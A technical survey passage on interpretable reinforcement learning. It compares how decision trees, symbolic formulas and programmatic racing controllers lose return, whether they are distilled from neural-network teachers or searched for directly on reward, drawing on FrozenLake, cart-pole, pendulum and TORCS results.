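The 4×4 grid allows an exact calculation because the solver proved that 0.96 is the best a depth-3 tree can do. The first of the three brackets in the identity for total loss is the loss from requiring a tree of this size, which is 1.00 − 0.96 = 0.04. The other two add up to 0.96 − 0.67 = 0.29. Limiting the tree to depth 3 therefore accounts for about an eighth of VIPER's loss. VIPER's tree has seven tests but earns no more than the best tree with three tests.

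Working out how much of the 0.29 is due to the teacher and how much to the search would require the tree that best imitates the teacher, which Vos and Verwer did not compute. That tree would not be hard to find for a fixed set of examples. The grid has only six tests, so there are 6⁷, or about 280,000, ways to fill a depth-3 tree with tests, and the best action for each leaf is the one with the most weight among the examples that reach it.

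Any teacher that makes more distinctions than the student can represent may cause this loss. The teacher here was an exact optimum, so the loss does not require a network with a convoluted solution.

### When greedy fitting is at fault

The teacher is not to blame for the even worse result on the XOR problem, a score of 0.34 against a possible 1.00. Each state is a random point in a square. One action is correct in the upper left and lower right quarters, and the other action is correct in the remaining two. A correct action earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and the next state is random regardless of the action.

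The student therefore visits the same states as the teacher, and every mistake reduces reward by the same amount, so maximizing agreement with the teacher also maximizes reward. A depth-2 tree can agree with the teacher everywhere, so the first two brackets are zero and the whole loss of 0.66 is search failure.

CART fails here because it chooses cuts one at a time, a well-known weakness of greedy methods. After any single vertical or horizontal cut of the square, each of the two actions is still correct in about half the states on either side, so no first cut looks useful without the second. With 200 random points, CART ends up following chance differences in the counts. The score of 0.34 corresponds to the correct action in about 67% of states.

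More freedom in the shape of the tree seems to help. In a later comparison, *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) limited trees to 16 leaves instead of limiting their depth, and VIPER scored 996.65 out of 1,000 on XOR. A depth-4 tree can also have 16 leaves, but every branch must stop after four tests, whereas a leaf limit allows some branches to go deeper.

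The same comparison raises doubts about the 12×12 FrozenLake result. With a DQN network as its teacher and up to 16 leaves, VIPER reached the goal in 62% of runs, nearly matching the network's 64%. These scores are undiscounted, so they cannot be compared directly with 0.19 or 0.68, but Vos and Verwer's claim that the earlier failure was an inherent problem of imitation learning now looks too strong. The network may have been easier to copy than the exact optimum, or the leaf limit may have suited the grid better. Distilling both teachers under both kinds of limit would separate these explanations.

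### When the solver does worse

Direct search can also fail. On tic-tac-toe, VIPER took about 21 seconds to find a depth-3 tree that scores 0.80, while OMDT's depth-3 tree scored only 0.43 after two hours. OMDT's tree cannot be the best at that depth, since OMDT had already found a depth-2 tree that scores 0.61. The program for this game has more than 60,000 variables and 218,000 constraints, and the solver was far from finished. VIPER's result, unlike the solver's, shows that some depth-3 tree earns at least 0.80, so the first bracket is at most 0.20.

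*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) later made the search faster by splitting it into rounds. Each round estimates how much return follows from each state under the current tree, then looks for the tree that chooses best according to those estimates. It gives more weight to states that the current tree visits often. VIPER weights states similarly but takes its values from a teacher instead of the current tree. Xiong and colleagues report finding good trees about ten times faster than existing methods, but they guarantee optimality only within each round, not for the final tree.

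*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool called DTPAYNT. The tool computes the best policy in a set of policies, without requiring it to be a tree, and then uses a logic solver to check whether any tree of the permitted depth can represent it. If one can, that tree is the best in the set. If not, the tool divides the set and repeats the process on each part, discarding any part whose best policy is no better than a tree it has already found. On one model with 1.5 million states, it reduced a tree from 236 tests to 22 and lost less than 1% of the return.

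In their illustrative maze, accepting a slightly longer average route halves the depth of the tree needed. A robot starts in the lower left corner and slips into an unintended neighbouring cell 10% of the time. The optimal policy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth four, while a depth-2 tree takes 13.3 steps, about 4% more. The smaller tree mostly avoids a staircase-shaped passage in one corner, and its actions are poor if the robot slips into the passage anyway. In a tree that copied the optimal policy exactly, most of the tree would deal with that corner.

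### Counting the bits

The FrozenLake trees are simple enough to measure in bits. The 12×12 grid has 11 places to cut between columns and 11 between rows, which makes 22 possible tests. Choosing one of them takes $\log_2 22\approx 4.46$ bits, and choosing one of four actions takes 2 bits. A full depth-3 tree therefore takes

$$7\times 4.46+8\times 2\approx 47\text{ bits.}$$

This agrees with Vos and Verwer's count of roughly $10^{14}$ possible trees. A lookup table with one action for each of the 144 cells takes 288 bits. The same arithmetic for the other depths gives a rough exchange rate between length and return:

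| Policy for FrozenLake 12×12 | Bits | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|
| Best depth-2 tree | 21 | 0.34 |
| OMDT's depth-3 tree | 47 | 0.68 |
| OMDT's depth-4 tree | 99 | 0.81 |
| Lookup table of the optimal policy | 288 | 1.00 |

If the language consists of such trees, the near-optimal description length is at most 47 bits at a tolerance of 0.32 and at most 99 bits at 0.19. The depth-2 row also gives a limited lower bound, because the solver proved that no depth-2 tree scores more than 0.34. Any better tree in this class must therefore be deeper.

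On the 4×4 grid, the tree is no shorter than a lookup table. With six possible tests, a depth-3 tree takes about 34 bits, while a table of actions for the 16 cells takes 32 and is exactly optimal. The table needs only 22 bits if it omits the four holes and the goal, where the action makes no difference. The tree may still be easier for a person to read, but its return of 0.96 is not evidence that FrozenLake has a compact solution. The 12×12 grid is a better test because the tree there is about a sixth of the length of the table, though it loses a third of the return.

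### Optimal teachers that differ only in their ties

A problem often has many optimal policies, because several actions can be equally good in the same state, and some of these policies fit in much smaller trees than others. For one model, STORM, a standard verification tool, computed an optimal policy that does not fit even in a tree of depth 5. Andriushchenko and colleagues found optimal policies for the same model that fit in a tree of depth 2. Anyone who used STORM's policy as the teacher would conclude that the problem needs a large tree.

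Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, reduced this effect to a grid of four cells. The goal is in the lower right corner, where any action earns the controller a point. The controller can solve the grid by testing only which column it is in, then going right from the left column and down from the right column.

Kohler and colleagues trained a teacher with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience and picks the action with the highest estimate. They compared two ways of breaking ties, choosing at random and choosing the first action on the list, over 100 runs each. The teacher became optimal either way, but students that copied the teacher with random tie-breaking found the optimal one-test tree more often, and VIPER found it almost every time.

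With the fixed order, the teacher usually ends up going left at the goal. This doesn't hurt its performance, but the teacher now uses three actions, and a tree with one test has only two leaves. Suppose the teacher goes right from both cells on the left, down from the upper right cell, and left at the goal. The tree "right, otherwise down" differs from the teacher only at the goal, while "right, otherwise left" differs only in the upper right cell. Since the controller stays at the goal once it gets there, most examples come from the goal, and a method that counts mismatches will choose "right, otherwise left".

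From either of the upper cells, that tree moves back and forth forever. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a random starting cell, its average return is about 50, compared with about 99 for the optimal tree. The first bracket is zero and the second is about 49, so the whole gap comes from the teacher.

VIPER's weighting should remove the goal from the data, because no action there is worse than any other and its weight should therefore be zero. The goal sometimes stays in, probably because Q-learning's estimates for the four actions are not exactly equal. These small errors give the goal a small weight, which adds up over its many examples. Marking the tied actions in the training data and letting the student use any of them would fix this. DTPAYNT can already use any tied action, as can any search that scores trees only by their return.

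### Why reinforcement learning struggles to build a tree

If the teacher can mislead, a natural alternative is to learn the tree directly from reward. Kohler and colleagues studied one such method, the iterative bounding Markov decision process, which Nicholay Topin and colleagues proposed in 2021. It makes building the tree part of the control problem, so ordinary reinforcement learning can learn the tree.

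The controller in this modified problem starts out knowing only the range of each coordinate. In the four-cell grid, $x$ and $y$ are both between 0 and 2. At each step it has two options:

- It can ask a question such as "is $x$ at most 1?", which narrows the range and earns a fixed reward $\zeta$. Its position does not change.
- It can move. It then receives the grid's normal reward, and the ranges go back to 0 to 2.

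A controller in the upper left cell might query $x$, receive the range 0 to 1, and move right. It would then query $x$ again, receive the range 1 to 2, and move down to the goal. If its choices depend only on the ranges and involve no chance, they form a tree in which each query is a test and each move is a leaf. The value of $\zeta$ determines how heavily a larger tree is penalized. On this grid, the one-test tree is the best deterministic policy for any $\zeta$ between 0 and 1.

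The learner must not use its true coordinates to choose an action, because it would then have no need to query them and there would be no tree to read off. Kohler and colleagues point out that this makes the task a *partially observable* decision process, in which the controller observes only part of the state. The controller also has no memory of earlier observations. Even when all the transition probabilities are known, finding the best deterministic policy of this kind is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

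Q-learning has a more specific difficulty because all four cells look the same before the first question. The value of asking about $x$ is therefore an average over the cells the controller might be in, which depends on how often the current policy visits each one. Changing what the learner does after one observation can change the values for all the others, so the estimates may never settle. Sometimes a random policy is better than any tree. A policy that tosses a coin to choose between right and down will eventually reach the goal without asking any questions.

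Kohler and colleagues tried 100 values of $\zeta$ between 0 and 1, with 100 runs for each. The most common result was a tree with no tests, which always makes the same move. At $\zeta=0.5$, Q-learning returned such a tree almost every time, even though the paper's formulas give it a value of about 50 in the modified problem, compared with about 74 for the one-test tree. Learning variants that use the hidden coordinates only during training found the one-test tree more often, but still not reliably.

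They then ran Q-learning with many settings, for a million steps per run. It found the optimal tree in 3% of runs. On the original grid, with the coordinates visible, it found the optimal policy in 50%. A third version kept the questions and their rewards but let the controller see its coordinates. Q-learning succeeded in about 50% of those runs too, so the low success rate came from hiding the coordinates rather than from the extra actions.

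A further test supports this. Kohler and colleagues built a problem in which the next state is random whatever the controller does, as in XOR. The average over hidden states therefore does not depend on the policy, and reinforcement learning consistently found the best tree.

The 3% result is purely a search failure, since the class contains an optimal tree and there is no teacher. It is also specific to this search method. With two possible tests and four possible actions at each leaf, there are only 32 trees with one test, so a program could try them all in a fraction of a second.

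Kohler and colleagues also repeated the cart-pole experiment from the 2021 paper, in which learning from reward had done about as well as imitation. They limited trees to depth two and ran each setting 20 times. The best settings averaged 139 out of 200 with a modified PPO and 53 with a modified DQN. Some trees scored up to 175, but the most frequent ones scored about 10 because they repeated the same push or question forever. A typical distilled tree scored 185, and the best reached 200. The original paper did not explain how it limited the depth, so Kohler and colleagues tried several methods, and their replication may differ from the original in ways that matter.

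They recommend giving up on this approach and concentrating on imitation, or on trees with a fixed shape, where only the tests and actions are learned.

### Training the tree itself on reward

Two recent methods learn trees from reward without adding questions to the control problem. The tree acts on the full state, as a network would, so the partial observability does not arise.

Vos and Verwer introduced DTPO in their 2024 comparison. It starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. In each round, it runs the current tree for 10,000 steps, estimates which actions turned out better than expected, raises their probabilities slightly, and fits a new tree to the adjusted probabilities. After 1,500 rounds, it returns the best tree found, with each leaf reduced to its most probable action.

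On 17 tasks, with up to 16 leaves, VIPER had the higher average score on ten and DTPO on seven, often by small margins. Some of the larger differences are informative:

| Task | VIPER | DTPO | DQN network (VIPER's teacher) | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, maximum 500 | 367 | 494 | 306 | 493 |
| 3D navigation, easier version | 0.0 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 53.2 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
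| Tic-tac-toe | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| FrozenLake 12×12 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Pendulum with two torques | −207 | −628 | −154 | −149 |

In the first three rows, VIPER did badly because its teacher had not learned the task. In tic-tac-toe the teacher was nearly perfect, but VIPER's tree still scored 0.31 below it. DTPO's result shows that a tree of the permitted size can earn at least 0.86, so at least 0.19 of the loss came from the teacher or the fitting, not from the surrogate class. VIPER had easily beaten OMDT on the same game, so neither result shows that tic-tac-toe favours imitation or direct search in general.

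FrozenLake is hard for DTPO because the only reward is at the goal, and a controller that moves at random on a large grid rarely gets there. The PPO network, which learns from reward in a similar way, did even worse. VIPER's tree benefited from a teacher that had already solved this exploration problem.

SYMPOL, the method in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2025), starts with a full tree of depth seven and adjusts its tests and actions by gradient descent. A hard test has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in its threshold usually changes nothing. SYMPOL therefore uses hard tests when the tree acts but calculates the gradient as if each test were smooth. Changing a test near the top can alter the whole policy, so SYMPOL also collects more experience per update as training goes on.

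Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with trees distilled from a PPO network by a simplified form of VIPER. Higher scores are better:

| Task | SYMPOL | Distilled, depth 5 | Distilled, depth 8 | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | −80 | −97 | −75 | −72 |
| LunarLander | −57 | −197 | −150 | 241 |
| Mountain car, continuous force | 94 | 97 | 96 | 95 |
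| Pendulum, continuous torque | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | −191 |

After pruning, SYMPOL's trees averaged 50.5 nodes, against 60.3 and 291.6 for the distilled trees. Marton and colleagues emphasize that SYMPOL has no distillation gap, which is true because they use the same tree they train, but this does not mean that the tree is good. On LunarLander, SYMPOL beat the distilled trees but scored almost 300 points below the network. The cause could be a limit on what the trees can represent or another search failure, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two.

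These results fit the advice of Kohler and colleagues better than they might seem to, because SYMPOL fixes the tree's shape in advance and discards unneeded parts. DTPO is a partial exception, since it rebuilds the whole tree each round and fixes only the maximum number of leaves.

The pendulum appears in both comparisons, with opposite results. When the motor had only two settings, full torque one way or the other, VIPER easily beat DTPO and came close to its teacher with 16 leaves. When the torque could take any value, even distilled trees of depth eight did very badly. SYMPOL's trees also have one fixed torque per leaf, yet they scored −323, so the tree class allows a much better controller. The fixed torques were therefore not to blame, as they were for VIPER's half-cheetah tree, and the smooth teacher was probably a poor one to copy. The two comparisons used different learning algorithms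 and fitting methods, so a fair test would train one PPO network with two torques and another with continuous torque, and distil both in the same way.

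## Control formulas: fitting a network compared with searching on reward

Short algebraic formulas are a natural surrogate class for continuous control because they can vary a motor's torque smoothly, unlike trees whose leaves output fixed values. They also allow a fairly clean comparison between copying a network and searching directly, because researchers have tried both on the same tasks, scoring candidate formulas either by their agreement with a network or by their return.

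### Breeding formulas

*Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (Hein, Udluft and Runkler, 2017) is aimed at machines like gas turbines, whose operators have plenty of recorded data but can't let a half-trained controller experiment on the equipment. So Hein and colleagues first trained neural networks on recorded data to predict how the system responds to each action. For mountain car and cart-pole, the data were 10,000 steps of random actions. They scored each candidate formula by its average return inside this learned *world model*, from a fixed set of starting states.

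The search itself is genetic programming, which evolves a population of formulas. It starts with random ones and builds each new generation from the last:

- 45% come from crossover, which swaps a piece of one high-scoring formula with a piece of another.
- 30% are new random formulas, which keep the population varied.
- The rest are good formulas carried over unchanged, simplified, or with slightly altered constants.

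After 1,000 generations, the program returns the best formula it found at each length. Each variable, constant, plus, minus or times adds 1 to the length, each division adds 2, and each "if" adds 5, so "angle + 0.5 × angular velocity" has length 5.

For comparison, Hein and colleagues trained a network policy in the same world model, recorded its actions over 70,000 to 100,000 steps, and used genetic programming to find formulas that predict those actions. This search scored formulas by prediction error instead of return and used populations ten times as large, but was otherwise the same. They then tested the formulas from both searches on the true system, which was also a simulation.

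In mountain car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The cart-pole task rewards bringing the cart to the middle of the track as well as balancing the pole. The industrial benchmark imitates a plant with three continuous controls, random disturbances and delayed effects, and its reward penalizes fuel consumption and wear. Its controller receives six readings from each of the last 30 steps, 180 inputs in total.

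| Task | Length of the network, written as a formula | Formulas chosen by return | Formulas fitted to the network, at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 1,581 | Nearly match the network in the world model from length 5 | Slightly worse |
| Cart-pole | 2,471 | Beat the network on the true system from length 11 | Worse at almost every length, and less consistent between runs |
| Industrial benchmark | 43,617 | Beat the network on the true system from length 11 | Break down completely |

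On mountain car, a formula of length 1, "push in the direction of the current velocity", is enough to get the car up the hill. The cart-pole formulas from ten separate runs used the same variables in nearly the same ratios and often differed only in an overall multiplier. Changing that multiplier apparently has little effect on the return, but it greatly affects prediction error. A search on return can therefore succeed by finding any of many similar formulas, while a search on agreement has to find one that also matches the network's scale.

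The network outperformed the formulas in the world model but not on the true system. Hein and colleagues conclude that it had learned to exploit errors in the model, which the short formulas were too simple to do. Even a perfect copy of the network would have had this flaw, which could explain a modest shortfall but hardly a breakdown. On the industrial benchmark, the formulas were also fitted separately for each of the three controls and then combined by total prediction error, so the process never tested how well they worked together.

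### Sampling formulas one symbol at a time

Landajuela and colleagues introduced a different search, deep symbolic policy, in *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (2021). A recurrent neural network writes formulas one symbol at a time, drawing each symbol with probabilities that depend on the symbols so far. It might draw a plus sign, then the pole's angle, then its angular velocity, which completes "angle + angular velocity". Each finished formula controls the system for some runs and is scored by its average return. The network itself never controls the system, so it isn't a teacher. Training shifts the network's probabilities towards the best-scoring fraction of formulas in each batch. Landajuela and colleagues call this *risk-seeking* because most formulas in a batch can be terrible as long as one is excellent.

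A robot with several joints needs a formula for each, and a good formula for one joint is hard to recognize while the others move at random. Landajuela and colleagues address this with "anchoring", which starts with a trained policy network controlling all the joints. The search then looks for a formula for one joint, scoring each candidate by the return it earns while the network runs the rest. It locks in the best formula and moves on to the next joint, until every joint has a formula. The network's behavior still affects the result, because the early formulas have to work alongside it. The search does without a teacher only on tasks with a single action.

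*Efficient Symbolic Policy Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Expression* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the results for eight environments next to those of its own method. The regression column repeats the 2021 figures for formulas fitted to a trained network's actions, so it is not a second measurement. The last column gives the best of seven deep reinforcement learning algorithms. Higher scores are better.

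| Environment | Actions | Regression on a network | Deep symbolic policy | Guo and colleagues | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 1 | 212 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mountain car | 1 | 95.2 | 99.1 | 94.0 | 95.4 |
| Pendulum | 1 | −1,207 | −155 | −152 | −145 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 1 | 637 | 9,150 | 9,360 | 9,360 |
| Inverted pendulum swing-up | 1 | −19 | 892 | 890 | 893 |
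| LunarLander | 2 | 56 | 261 | 284 | 277 |
| Hopper | 3 | 47 | 2,122 | 2,442 | 2,744 |
| BipedalWalker | 4 | −111 | 312 | 309 | 314 |

Regression is competitive on mountain car, as it was for Hein and colleagues, but fails badly in every other environment. Except possibly on Hopper, the formula class is not the cause. On cart-pole, for example, Guo and colleagues found that a force of 17.17 times the pole's angle plus 1.2 times its angular velocity earns the full 1,000 points. Hopper is the only environment where both direct searches fall well short of the best network, by 11% and 23%, and the cause could be either the formula class or the search.

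Guo and colleagues train a network whose units compute operations like sine, multiplication and division, and gradually remove connections until what remains is a short formula. They train on reward, without starting from a trained policy, and use gradual pruning instead of evolution or sampling. Their method took thousands of times fewer environment steps than deep symbolic policy. Searching on return therefore works with at least three quite different procedures, so the contrast with regression is unlikely to be due to one lucky search algorithm.

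### How a close copy can fail

Suppose a car drives for 100 steps along a wide, empty road and earns a point for each step it completes. The action is how many metres it moves sideways. An obstacle stands just after step 50 and reaches 0.8 metres to either side of the car's initial line. The teacher drives straight, moves one metre to the left at step 50, drives straight again, and earns 100 points. Now compare two formulas:

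| Formula | States where it matches the teacher | Mean squared error | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always move 0 | 99 of 100 | 0.010 | 50 |
| Always move 0.1 to the left | 0 of 100 | 0.018 | 100 |

The second formula never matches the teacher's actions, but it drifts five metres to the left by step 50 and easily misses the obstacle. A search that minimizes error picks the first formula, which crashes. Labelling more states would not help, because the first formula visits exactly the states the teacher visits until the crash. Weighting step 50 more heavily would help, and VIPER's weighting does this when the actions are discrete.

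Small errors can also accumulate. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) study imitators that learn only from recordings of an expert. When actions come from a short list, an imitator can match the expert exactly in most states, and the damage from its mistakes grows at most polynomially with the length of the run. When actions are continuous, the imitator is nearly always slightly off. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for some systems the resulting error grows exponentially, even if the expert is smooth and disturbances to the system die out on their own. In one of their simulations, a network trained to copy the expert's actions by minimizing squared error ended up further off course than a controller that did nothing.

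The theorem covers smooth policies without randomness, which include most of the fitted formulas. If the system itself is unstable, as a balanced pole is, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential growth in error in the worst case. Small errors matter less in mountain car, where a car that pushes slightly too weakly reaches the top a little later. This difference fits both sets of results, but the theorems are worst-case statements about systems with unknown physics, and nobody has shown that they describe what happened on cart-pole. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain copying works if the expert's recorded runs are spread widely enough and its actions keep the system stable.

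### A pendulum program found by imitation

DAgger is the usual remedy for such drift. In the survey by Kohler and colleagues, students trained with DAgger did better than those trained only on the teacher's own runs. Hein and colleagues' regression used only the network's own runs.

*Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) applies the remedy to programs, on a task in which a motor has to swing a pendulum up and balance it. The teacher is a network with two hidden layers of 24 units. In each iteration, the algorithm tries replacing every part of the current program with every valid expression up to a fixed depth, and keeps the variant that best predicts the teacher's actions. It then adds new examples as DAgger does and searches again. After four iterations it had found a program that swings the pendulum up and balances it, almost as well as the network:

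$$\text{torque}=\sin\theta\cdot\cos\!\Big(\exp\big(\operatorname{sign}(\omega+e^{2\cos\theta}-1)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle from upright and $\omega$ is the angular velocity. The sign is either +1 or −1, so the cosine takes only two values, −0.91 and 0.93. The program applies a torque of about $0.9\sin\theta$, and a single test determines its direction. Near the upright position the cosine is −0.91 unless the pendulum is moving very fast, so the motor pushes against the lean.

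Imitation can thus find a short, good program on a task where the 2021 regression baseline scored −1,207. The extra labels are a likely reason, but the language and the search also differed. Rerunning the 2021 regression with those labels added would show whether they explain the difference.

### Where agreement is a good enough target

*What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026) partly succeeds in distilling a network that decides how much of an asset to hold to offset an option's risk. The student is the standard Black-Scholes rule plus a short correction formula fitted to the network. It often keeps the network's advantage over Black-Scholes, but it is not a better replacement in every case. The formula's inputs are the asset's price relative to the option's strike price, the time to expiry and the implied volatility. A small trader's decisions change none of these, so a mistake today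 does not lead to unfamiliar inputs tomorrow. The student also starts from Black-Scholes, which already works fairly well.

A formula can also take its form from a trained network and its numbers from a search on performance. *Discovering Interpretable Multi-Parameter Control Policies for Evolutionary Algorithms Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concerns controllers that adjust an optimization algorithm's settings while it runs. It presents a formula written by hand after studying a trained network's behavior, then refined with an automatic tuner. The hand-written and tuned versions both beat all existing baselines on problems of sizes up to 40,000, far larger than most networks would be trained for. Since a person designed the formula, the result provides little evidence about automated fitting. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025)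 describes a search for racing programs that optimizes a mixture of agreement with the teacher and return.

Formulas that predict how a system moves, like those that control it, can fit individual steps best without performing best over a whole run. In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026), the formula with the lowest regression error had complexity 30, but one with complexity 23 reproduced full trajectories better.

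Both objectives remain in use. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026), which distils the networks of simulated creatures, defines the best student as the one that matches the largest percentage of the network's actions. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) searches for programs in 14 games without a network to copy.

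### Was the network needlessly complicated?

The cart-pole formula of Guo and colleagues reaches the maximum score, so the first bracket of the identity is zero for formulas of that length. The 788 points that regression lost must therefore come from the second and third brackets, which cover the choice of target and the search.

Hein and colleagues found that cart-pole formulas fitted to the network varied more from run to run than those chosen by return. They suggest that the network's outputs may be highly non-linear and therefore hard to fit. They may be right, but their experiment changed the objective while keeping the same teacher, so it doesn't test whether another network would be easier to fit. The imitation loss alone could produce the whole gap. In the road example, the teacher is very simple, yet copying it still halves the return.

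The pendulum study keeps the objective the same and changes the teacher. The algorithm copied both the network and a short hand-written program that could be expressed in the student's language. It needed about ten iterations to find a copy of the program that could swing the pendulum up from any state, and four to find a working copy of the network. On this one small task, the simple teacher was no easier to copy.

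The same study has the best evidence that the network was more complicated than it needed to be. By iteration 56, the search on the network's actions had grown the program to 121 tokens. This program matched the network more closely than the short one did, but its return was only slightly higher. Most of the added length therefore went into matching behaviour that barely affects the return, though the local search builds on its own earlier programs and may well have used more tokens than the match required.

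## Racing programs in TORCS: keeping the teacher close to the student

The most direct way to test whether the teacher affects the result is to change the teacher while keeping the student's language the same. Studies using The Open Racing Car Simulator (TORCS) come close to doing this. They use a practice mode without race strategy such as pit stops. A controller reads 29 sensors, including engine speed and the car's distance from the centre line, and sets the acceleration and steering.

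### A language of feedback controllers

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, wrote their racing programs in a language built around PID controllers, the standard feedback rule in engineering. A PID controller holds a sensor reading near a target by adding three terms, which are proportional to the current error, the sum of recent errors, and the latest change in the error. A program can use "if" tests to switch between controllers. The search chooses the tests and all the constants.

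This is the acceleration program it found on Aalborg, a track with many turns:

```
if −0.001 < position < 0.001
then 3.97 × (0.44 − rpm) + 0.01 × sum(0.44 − rpm) + 48.79 × (previous rpm − rpm)
else 3.97 × (0.40 − rpm) + 0.01 × sum(0.40 − rpm) + 48.79 × (previous rpm − rpm)
```

The first line checks whether the car is almost exactly on the centre line. If it is, the second line adjusts the accelerator to bring the engine speed, on a scale from 0 to 1, towards 0.44. Suppose the engine speed is 0.400 and was 0.398 one step ago. The first term is 3.97 × 0.04, or about 0.16. The second adds up the errors of the last five readings and contributes about 0.002. The third is 48.79 × (−0.002), or about −0.10, because the engine is already speeding up. The total is 0.06, a light press on the accelerator. The last line does the same with a target of 0.40, so the car goes a little slower when it is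 off the centre line.

The steering program is even simpler: a single PID controller that targets the centre line, with no conditional. For the acceleration program, Verma and colleagues proved that if the engine speed has barely changed over the last six readings, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. They knew of no tool that could verify their network of three 600-unit layers in a reasonable time.

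### Searching for a program that agrees with the network

Their algorithm, neurally directed program search (NDPS), starts by training a network with DDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. The network drives one lap, and its sensor readings and actions become the first examples. NDPS then fits several programs to these examples, tries them on the track and starts from the one with the highest reward. Each round of the search has three steps:

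1. Drive a lap with the current program and add the network's labels for those states, as in DAgger.
2. List programs with a similar structure, shorter ones first, and tune their constants to match the examples.
3. Switch to the program closest to the network's actions.

The search stops when the reward no longer improves. Reward therefore decides where the search begins and ends, while agreement with the network guides everything in between. Verma and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, allowing each version twelve hours. The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds:

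| Controller | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0:54 | 1:50 |
| NDPS program | 1:02 | 2:39 |
| NDPS program without "if" tests | 1:02 | 2:45 |
| Program found without a teacher | 2:07 | None completed the race |
| NDPS without labels for the program's own states | None | None |
| NDPS without the PID structure | None | None |

The program's laps take 13% longer than the network's on the easier track and 45% longer on Aalborg. The "if" tests hardly matter, so the program drives mostly with one PID controller for each action.

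Searching without a teacher did much worse in TORCS, whereas formulas chosen by return usually beat those fitted to a network. One likely reason is that measuring a racing program's return requires a drive in the simulator, while checking its agreement with the teacher requires only recorded examples.

### A teacher that stays near the program

The NDPS network learns to drive without any regard for what a PID program can express. In 2019, Verma and colleagues replaced it with a teacher made from the current program. Their method, PROPEL, adds a small correction from a network $f$ to the program $\pi$:

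$$h(s)=\pi(s)+\lambda f(s)$$

PROPEL first holds the program fixed and uses DDPG to train $f$ until the mixture $h$ drives better. It then fits a new program to the mixture's actions, using DAgger-style labels as in NDPS. The new program replaces the old one and the two steps repeat.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the network's steering output lies between −1 and 1. The teacher's steering then differs from the current program's by at most 0.1 in any state. The current program belongs to the language, so at least one program in the language matches the teacher to within 0.1 everywhere. There is no such guarantee for a network trained on its own. However, each improvement is small, and fitting a new program to the teacher may lose it if no program can express the correction.

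Verma and colleagues prove a bound on how far the programs from $T$ rounds are, on average, from the best program in the language, $\pi^*$. Here $J$ is a cost, so lower is better:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}J(\pi_t)\Big]-J(\pi^*)=O\Big(\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{T}+\delta}+b\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise in the gradient estimates, $b$ is their systematic error, and $\delta$ is an upper bound on the distance between the program that the search finds and the one nearest the teacher. More rounds shrink the $1/T$ term toward zero but do not reduce $\delta$ or $b$. A small $\delta$ requires the search to find nearly the best imitator every time, which is a strong assumption for a search over programs.

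The proof also assumes that the cost is convex in the policy, meaning that a policy that averages two others' actions never has a higher cost than the average of their costs. Driving easily violates this assumption. If one policy passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, their average drives straight into it. The theorem therefore explains why the method might work but doesn't guarantee that it will on a real track.

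### How much of the gap closed

PROPEL normally starts from a slow hand-written PID controller. Verma and colleagues compared PROPEL with NDPS on five tracks, running each method 25 times. Each cell in the table gives the median lap time in seconds and the share of runs that crashed. A dash means more than half the runs crashed.

| Track | Hand-written controller | Network | NDPS program | PROPEL program | PROPEL program, started from the network |
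|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 313, 0% | 79, 24% | 108, 24% | 94, 4% | 98, 12% |
| E-Road | 323, 0% | 90, 28% | 127, 28% | 119, 4% | 108, 8% |
| Aalborg | 244, 0% | 101, 40% | 163, 40% | 147, 12% | 140, 48% |
| Ruudskogen | 340, 0% | –, 68% | –, 68% | 125, 16% | –, 68% |
| Alpine-2 | 403, 0% | –, 92% | –, 92% | 257, 16% | –, 92% |

On the first three tracks, PROPEL closed 50%, 21% and 26% of the lap-time gap between the NDPS program and the network. On the last two there is no gap to measure, because the network usually crashes.

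These percentages somewhat overstate how much faster PROPEL's laps are. A crash counts as an infinite lap time, so a method that crashes less often gets a lower median even if its laps are no faster. On Aalborg, 10 of the 25 NDPS programs crashed, so the NDPS median is the third-slowest lap among the 15 that finished.

The last column is more informative because comparing it with the NDPS column shows what PROPEL's extra rounds add. NDPS amounts to PROPEL's first fit to a trained network, with no further rounds. On Aalborg, 12 of the 25 programs in the last column crashed, so the median is the slowest lap that any of them finished, but it is still 23 seconds faster than the NDPS median. On E-Road, the extra rounds closed half the gap.

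They made no difference on Ruudskogen and Alpine-2, where the crash rates are the same as the network's. PROPEL finishes those tracks only when it starts from the hand-written controller, so its success there is largely due to that controller.

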